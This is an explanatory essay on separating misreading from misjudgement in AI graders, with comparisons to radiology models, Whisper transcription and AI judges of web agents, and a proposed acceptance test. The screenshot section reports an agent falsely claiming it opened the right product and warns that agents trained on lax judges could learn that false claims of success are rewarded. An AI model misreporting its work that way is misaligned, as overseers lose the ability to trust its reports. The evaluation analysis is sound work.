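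The rules for spotting misreadings may also have led GPT-5.1 to label students' real mistakes as misreadings. GPT-5.1 had the correct final answer when it labelled the passages, and one rule was to treat a passage as a suspected misreading if adding or removing a minus sign made the working consistent. If a student wrote 4x = −3 and then x = 0.75, GPT-5.1 could label the student's own error as a misreading under this rule. Another rule was not to attribute a mistake in the middle of the working to the student if the final answer was right.

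### Transcribing before seeing the answer key

Forensic scientists face a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner who has studied a suspect's print may start to see its features in a smudged print from a crime scene. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Letter to the Editor: Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first analyses the crime-scene print on its own and records their confidence in the conclusions. The examiner sees the suspect's print only after that, and the procedure limits how they can then revise the first analysis. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that examiners should document any changes they make.

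The examiner needs the suspect's print to make a comparison, but *Biased and Biasing* argues that even necessary information can distort what an examiner sees. It reports that the FBI moved towards a more linear approach partly because it had wrongly matched the fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official review had found that circular reasoning contributed to the error.

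In grading, the student's page corresponds to the crime-scene print and the answer key to the suspect's. The equivalent procedure would be:

1. A model transcribes the page without the key and notes any doubtful symbols.
2. The system saves the transcription.
3. A second call marks the transcription using the rubric and the key.
4. If anyone later changes the transcription, the system records the change and the reason.

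Sun and colleagues' first round of marking already followed the main steps, because the transcribing models had the problem but not the key. Their regrading then used the key in deciding what the student had written.

The marking model needs the key. When Perš and colleagues removed the reference solution from their grader, its accuracy fell substantially and it gave too many marks. If transcription and marking run as separate calls, the key can be given only to the marking model. This separation is stricter than a human examiner's, because the key doesn't carry over to a new call unless someone includes it in the prompt.

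Withholding the key doesn't remove every expectation, since a model can work out the answer itself. Lee and colleagues found that instructing two small models not to correct anything reduced the additional errors on altered pages by roughly 30 to 50 percent. It also raised the word error rate on unaltered pages, from 0.29 to 0.66 percent for Qwen3-VL-4B. The instruction would probably make transcriptions more faithful for students who made mistakes, but might make them slightly worse for students who made none.

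It is less clear whether the transcribing model should see the problem. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the forensic procedure in which experts examine the evidence itself before any other relevant information. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before the suspect's writing. Under a strict application, the model would transcribe the page before seeing even the question, and would lose context that helps it read ambiguous symbols.

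Forensic researchers also disagree about how much the procedure matters. *Do Observer Effects Matter?* (Koppl, Charlton and colleagues, 2015) criticises the methods of a study that tried to estimate the size of the problem and the value of sequential unmasking. For AI graders, Grabowski's experiment is better evidence that the key affects reading, though it tested only single letters.

### What separate transcription costs

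Levine and colleagues used a single call because earlier work had found it more accurate than transcribing and marking separately. They cite a two-page paper that three of them published in the proceedings of SIGCSE 2026, a computer science education conference. They give no figures from it, so it is unclear how large the difference was or whether it would hold for other models.

Other evidence is mixed. In preliminary tests, Donaldson and colleagues found that giving models the image consistently worked better than converting it first with tools such as MathPix. That result may be due more to the tools than to the use of two stages, since MathPix did much worse than a general-purpose model in Yu and colleagues' comparison. In Nath and colleagues' study, all nine models located mistakes better when they transcribed first.

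Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, compared the two approaches on physics and geometry problems with diagrams. The models had to solve the problems, not mark students' work. They worked either from the image or from a description they had written themselves, sometimes with access to the question. The table gives the percentage of physics problems each model solved.

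| Model | From the image | From its own description | From its own description, written with the question | From a human's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.0% | 55.9% | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.2% | 36.0% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 26.2% | 25.5% | 29.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 27.0% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.0% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 22.2% |

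Describing the image first helped Gemini a great deal and made little difference to most of the other models. On geometry, Gemini gained about 6 points and the other four lost between 2 and 4.4. Showing the models the question made their descriptions more accurate in physics but less accurate in geometry, where the questions were short and the models invented details. These models are old, but the results suggest that the effect of a separate transcription depends on the model and the kind of work. An instructor would have to run both designs on a sample of real scripts to measure that effect.

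A compromise is to keep one call but have the model describe the image before it reasons. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) cites recent work in which this order alone improved final performance. But in a one-call grader, the answer key can still influence the transcription, even if the model writes it first.

Even if a separate transcription is less accurate overall, its errors may be easier to find. Without the key, nearly all the marking errors in Grabowski's experiment lowered students' marks, and students who see their transcriptions have good reason to report such errors.

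## What the division tells us about AI evaluators of scans, speech and screenshots

An AI system that evaluates a chest X-ray, a recorded consultation or a screenshot can also misread what is there or misjudge what it has read. Researchers can test these systems the same way they test graders, but they can't reuse the percentages, which depend on the quality of the input, the task and the model. AlGhamdi notes that even within grading, reliability varies with the model, the prompt, the form of the answers and how specific the rubric is.

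The tests work best when people can agree on what was there and write it down as text without losing anything important. Errors are also easier to catch if the person affected can check that record. A student's final answer of x = −0.75 meets these conditions because two people can usually agree that it is on the page, typing it loses almost nothing, and the student knows what they wrote.

### Scans

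Radiologists have divided their errors in a similar way since the 1970s, when Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they looked for small spots on chest X-rays. In a search error, the radiologist never looked at the spot. In a recognition error, they looked too briefly to recognise it. In a decision error, they looked at it for some time and still didn't report it. Eye tracking provided evidence of which stage had failed without relying on the radiologist's own account, and users of commercial vision models have no comparable evidence.

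Radiologists today commonly divide errors into perceptual and interpretive ones. *CheXthought* (2026), which collected the reasoning of 501 radiologists and trainees, cites estimates that perceptual errors cause 60 to 80 percent of diagnostic mistakes. The 75 percent estimated for Gemini 3 Flash on handwritten mathematics falls within that range, but the categories are different. Radiologists usually count a visible abnormality missing from a report as a perceptual error, even if the report's writer had looked straight at it. Kundel and Nodine would have called some of those cases decision errors.

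Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues applied the newer division to AI in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). They gave five models 50 difficult scans, each with a single agreed diagnosis. Board-certified radiologists scored 83 percent, trainees 45 percent and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and described three main kinds of error: perceptual errors, interpretive errors, and contradictions between the findings and the conclusion. They write that perceptual errors were prevalent but don't publish counts, so we can't compare the share of perceptual errors with the results of the grading studies.

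Their examples show how hard such a count would be. One scan showed a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, described cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Datta and colleagues say the imagined cysts led to the diagnosis, but the diagnosis may have come first and led the model to describe cysts to match, much as a grader might report the answer it expects. In another case, GPT-5 identified two abnormal connections between bones in a foot but named only one in its diagnosis. Datta and colleagues think this was probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis. If so, the prompt caused the omission, and the model neither misread nor misjudged the scan.

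In *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*, Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025) tested five older models on 100 brain and spine cases and counted errors. Their raters agreed fairly well on the kinds of error (a kappa of 0.72). The table gives the percentage of cases with each problem for three of the models.

| Problem | Gemini 2.0 | OpenAI o1 | Grok-2-vision |
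|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong anatomical location | 26% | 29% | 53% |
| Inaccurate description of findings | 35% | 43% | 72% |
| Wrong type of scan | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Invented findings | 17% | 19% | 42% |
| Overlooked abnormalities | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 65% | 73% | 91% |

Gemini's first five figures add up to 111 percent, so some cases had more than one problem. The figures are rates per case, so they don't show what share of the wrong diagnoses each problem caused. All five categories concern what is in the image, so a model that described a scan perfectly and then named the wrong disease would have no error in any of them. The study shows that these models often misdescribed scans, but it doesn't show whether misreading caused more wrong diagnoses than misjudgement. A neuroradiologist had also chosen images that clearly showed the disease, so the models had little need to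 search for it.

A substitution test could help to separate the causes, but it needs a correct description of the scan. Meddeb and colleagues describe a study by Schramm and others in which GPT-4V diagnosed 69 percent of brain MRI cases correctly when it had the image, annotations, the patient's history and a written description. The description helped most, and the model did poorly with the image alone. This is weaker evidence of a reading problem than it seems, because the description also supplies some of the judgement. A radiologist who writes one has already decided which features matter, and some of the terms come close to naming the disease. "Dural tail", for instance, describes a thickened strip of membrane beside a tumour, and it suggests that the tumour is a meningioma.

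*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) raises the same difficulty. Models did worse on medical images when they reasoned step by step, and adding descriptions written by an expert-level model largely made up for the loss. The paper attributes the loss to poor perception, but the descriptions may also have contained expert judgement.

Changing the image can test whether a model relies on it, without the need for a description. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, and swapped each X-ray for one that reversed the correct answer. A model that relied on the image should have changed its answer, but four of the systems kept about half of the answers they had originally got right. Another system answered yes to every question. A medical model given only the questions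 scored 55.3 percent, which was higher than the scores of two systems that had the images.

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model read the scan. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* reports that on 233 questions from Japan's radiology board exam, OpenAI's o3 scored 72 percent with the images and 67 percent without them. In the later *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, GPT-5.1 still did not benefit significantly from the images. Gemini 3 Pro made better use of them, and radiologists rarely rated its descriptions of the findings poor. These two models were released at about the same time but differed greatly in how much they used the images, so a share measured on one would be a poor guide to the other.

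The errors also affect some patients more than others. *HalluCXR* (2026) counted 44,888 errors in models' descriptions of chest X-rays. Half were invented findings and 30 percent were omissions. The models tended to invent common findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and to miss rarer ones, including 75 percent of fractures and 71 percent of collapsed lungs. This resembles over-correction, since the models reported what X-rays usually show. A good average could therefore hide poor results for patients with unusual conditions, who usually need a second radiologist to check the reading.

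### Recorded speech

Some systems that write medical notes have two stages, like a two-stage grader. A speech recogniser transcribes the consultation, and a language model decides what belongs in the note.

Speech recognisers sometimes invent text. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper, to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings used to study aphasia. Aphasia is a language impairment that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 percent of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence.

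Recordings without speech allow a cleaner test because the correct transcript is empty. Any text is a transcription error, and nobody has to judge what a speaker meant. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of such recordings. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers produced text for between 25 and 36 percent of noise-only files. A system that the researchers trained to recognise uncertain signals produced text for 4.5 percent.

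The gap between 1 percent and 40 percent shows how much an error rate depends on the input. The studies may have used different versions of Whisper, but the main difference is probably that one used recordings of people talking and the other used sounds such as music or noise. A real consultation has both speech and silence, so a clinic that wants to know its own rate would have to test recordings from its own rooms.

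Even then, it would know only how often the transcripts contain invented text. The language model might leave an invented phrase out of the note, making that phrase a masked error. It could also make its own mistakes. Suppose a patient says "no chest pain" and the note reads "reports chest pain". The recogniser made the error if the transcript lacks the word "no", and the language model made it if the transcript is correct. A substitution test with careful human transcripts could measure how many errors come from each across many consultations. A system that writes notes directly from the audio in a single call is as hard to divide as a one-call grader.

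A transcript is a good record of the words in a consultation, since two people can settle most disagreements by replaying the recording. It is less good at recording how the patient spoke, and "I'm fine" after a long pause may mean something different to a doctor from "I'm fine" said at once. Omissions are also harder to count than in grading, because a note is supposed to leave out most of what people say. Two doctors could agree on every word of the transcript and disagree about whether the note should mention a cough.

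A second recogniser isn't a safe substitute for human listeners. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that developers trained some other recognisers, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. Two related recognisers could therefore invent the same phrase, and a clinic might take their agreement as confirmation.

Patients could check a transcript better than anyone because they know what they said, but they may see only the finished note, days later. If the clinic has deleted the recording, nobody can settle a dispute. Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in transcripts of recordings with long pauses or little speech. People with aphasia often pause to find a word, and many also have trouble reading and writing, so those most exposed to the errors may find it hardest to correct them.

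### Screenshots

AI agents can operate a web browser to shop, search or fill in forms, and developers often use a second model to judge whether an agent succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on 1,302 attempts at web tasks. Six experts watched the attempts step by step and decided which had succeeded. When two experts labelled the same attempt, they agreed 89.3 percent of the time.

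The judges accepted too many failed attempts. The most precise of them used GPT-4o, and the experts agreed with 69.8 percent of the successes it reported. It recognised 83.1 percent of the attempts that the experts considered successful, but for every 100 such attempts it also accepted about 36 failures.

Lù and colleagues also varied the information about the final web page that they gave a judge based on the smaller GPT-4o mini. It received a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page, like those screen readers use), both, or neither. In every condition, the judge also received the agent's actions and reasoning.

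| Judge's view of the final page | Reported successes that were real | Real successes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge was nearly as accurate without seeing the page, which suggests that it relied mostly on the agent's account. A judge like this could have a low rate of misread screenshots because it hardly uses them. Its verdicts would still depend on how accurately the agent had read the page. In one example, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the wrong product and wrote that it was the right one, and a judge with no screenshot accepted that claim.

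Lù and colleagues describe several kinds of error but don't count them. Some are clearly misjudgements. One agent found a driving time but reported that the task was impossible. The judge noted that the time was on the screen and accepted the attempt despite that report. Others are ambiguous. A user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent only put it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The judge may have misread the page, or it may have read the page correctly and treated adding the cereal to the basket as close enough.

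Many web tasks leave a better record than a screenshot. A shop's database, for example, shows whether anyone placed an order. But an evaluator with an exact record can still judge it badly. The benchmarks in this study had automatic checks, written as fixed rules, that recognised only 55.9 percent of the real successes. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. A grader makes the same kind of mistake when it rejects −0.75 because the key has −3/4.

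The user who wanted cereal can check their order history and will notice if nothing arrives. When developers use a judge's verdicts to train new agents, no customer is waiting who would notice a wrong verdict. An agent could then learn that falsely claiming success is rewarded as much as completing the task. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges may well read pages better. A developer can check whether a judge uses the page by repeating the comparison with and without it.

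### What the 73 percent in Humanity's First Exam measures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which looks much like the misreading share in grading. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but on average they answered all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries only 85.8 percent of the time.

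Kelly and colleagues wrote each question to test one ability, so that a wrong answer would reveal which ability had failed, and sorted the questions into categories. The 73 percent therefore seems to be the share of wrong answers that came from visual questions, rather than the result of examining what went wrong in each answer. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. If a model saw every colour correctly but picked the second letter, its mistake would have little to do with vision but would presumably still count towards the visual total.

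A share calculated like this also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model gets 6 percent of visual questions and 2 percent of text questions wrong. On a test with 100 of each, it makes 6 visual errors and 2 text errors, so 75 percent of its errors are visual. With 300 text questions instead, the same model makes 6 errors of each kind, and the visual share falls to 50 percent. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the test concentrates on the weaknesses those models had in mid-2026.

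Their better evidence for a vision problem is that extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text. Datta and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5, which scored 25 percent on the scans at its lowest reasoning setting and 26 percent at its highest, though the highest setting took six times as long. Thinking for longer may not help a model that has misread an image, but a lack of medical knowledge could produce the same result on the scans.

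Other studies of vision show why the method of separating errors matters. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can answer, warns that accuracy alone doesn't isolate the cause of an error. *StateSight* (2026) examined models' written working on spatial puzzles. Its largest error category was misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the image, and some answers combined several types of error. In their study of physics and geometry problems, Jaiswal and colleagues count an incorrect scientific explanation of a diagram as a perception error, which a physics examiner would probably call a misunderstanding of physics. If researchers classify errors so differently, their percentages can differ even when the models make the same mistakes.

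### An acceptance test

Anyone who plans to rely on one of these systems should therefore measure its errors on their own material. In the European Union, AI exam graders will also have to meet legal requirements, because the EU AI Act treats AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

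An instructor could test a two-stage grader as follows, after deciding what error rate would be acceptable:

1. Take a random sample of real scripts, photographed in the way students will photograph them. Have two people independently transcribe each page without seeing the AI's transcription, then agree on a reference record.
2. Double-mark the scripts to get the reference marks.
3. Run the grader as normal. Then give its judging stage the reference record, and give its transcription to a human marker who can't see the page.
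4. Compare the results for different groups, including neat and untidy handwriting and clear and blurred images.
5. Report how many items in every 100 the grader misreads and how many it misjudges, as well as the share of errors from each cause.

The third step can show which stage to improve. Suppose the grader gets 5 percent of items wrong when it works from the AI's transcription and 2 percent wrong when it works from the reference record. If a human marker gets 4 percent wrong from the AI's transcription, the transcription is the main problem. But if the human gets only 1 percent wrong, the transcription contained enough information to mark from, and a better judging model might work around the misreadings too. If the system reads and grades in a single call, the instructor can't replace either stage separately, but can remove the answer key or swap the image and see whether the result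 changes.

The people who make the reference record are worth testing too. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports and had two radiologists read each report without knowing where the errors were or how many to expect. They recorded almost no errors in reports without planted ones. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they recorded an average of 4.2, so they either missed some or didn't regard them as errors. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists considered 71 percent of the invented findings insignificant. An instructor could change a few symbols in some transcriptions and see whether the people checking them notice.

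Human agreement also limits how closely the test can require an AI to match a person's scores. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images that an AI judge had also scored. On average, two of them gave the same score only 57.6 percent of the time, and the AI agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with one another. A rule requiring the AI to match one person's scores 90 percent of the time would have rejected the other three people too.

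The same study shows a risk in choosing which cases to check. Its researchers took equal numbers of images from each level of the AI's scores, so they had to weight the results to represent the full set. Without the weights, one of their estimates of the judge's bias would have been off by more than 0.38 points. Weighting can also change the division of errors, for example when a grader flags 200 of its 2,000 decisions as doubtful and an instructor checks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones.

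| | Flagged | Unflagged | Checked sample, unweighted | All 2,000, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 200 | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Checked | 100 | 100 | 200 | – |
| Errors | 30 | 4 | 34 (17%) | 132 (6.6%) |
| Misreadings | 24 | 1 | 25 | 66 |
| Misreading share | 80% | 25% | 74% | 50% |

Each error among the flagged decisions represents two in the full set, and each error among the unflagged decisions represents 18. After weighting, misreadings fall from about three quarters of the errors to half. The weighted figure is the right one to use, but it depends heavily on four unflagged errors, so the instructor would need to check many more unflagged decisions before relying on it.

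The number of errors needed is easy to calculate for a simple random sample. If the true misreading share is p and the instructor wants a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus d, then

> errors needed = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a share of 75 percent and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 72 errors. Finding that many would take about 1,440 items if the grader gets 5 percent wrong and 7,200 if it gets 1 percent wrong, so the share becomes harder to measure as the grader improves. To measure the share this precisely for separate groups, the instructor would need about 72 errors from each group.

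Estimating error rates takes far fewer items. With the same 1,440 items, the overall error rate would be 5 percent, give or take about 1.1 percentage points, and the misreading rate would be 3.75 percent, give or take about 1 point. An instructor who can manage only a few hundred items should focus on these rates.

All these calculations assume that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. A student with untidy handwriting may lose several marks to misreading on the same script. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by

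> 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For the share, m is the average number of errors on a script that has any, and ρ is how strongly errors on the same script tend to have the same cause, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (always the same cause). With four errors per affected script and a ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9, so the instructor would need about 137 errors and 2,700 items. If every error on a script had the same cause, errors after the first would add no information about the share, and the instructor would need 72 different scripts with errors.
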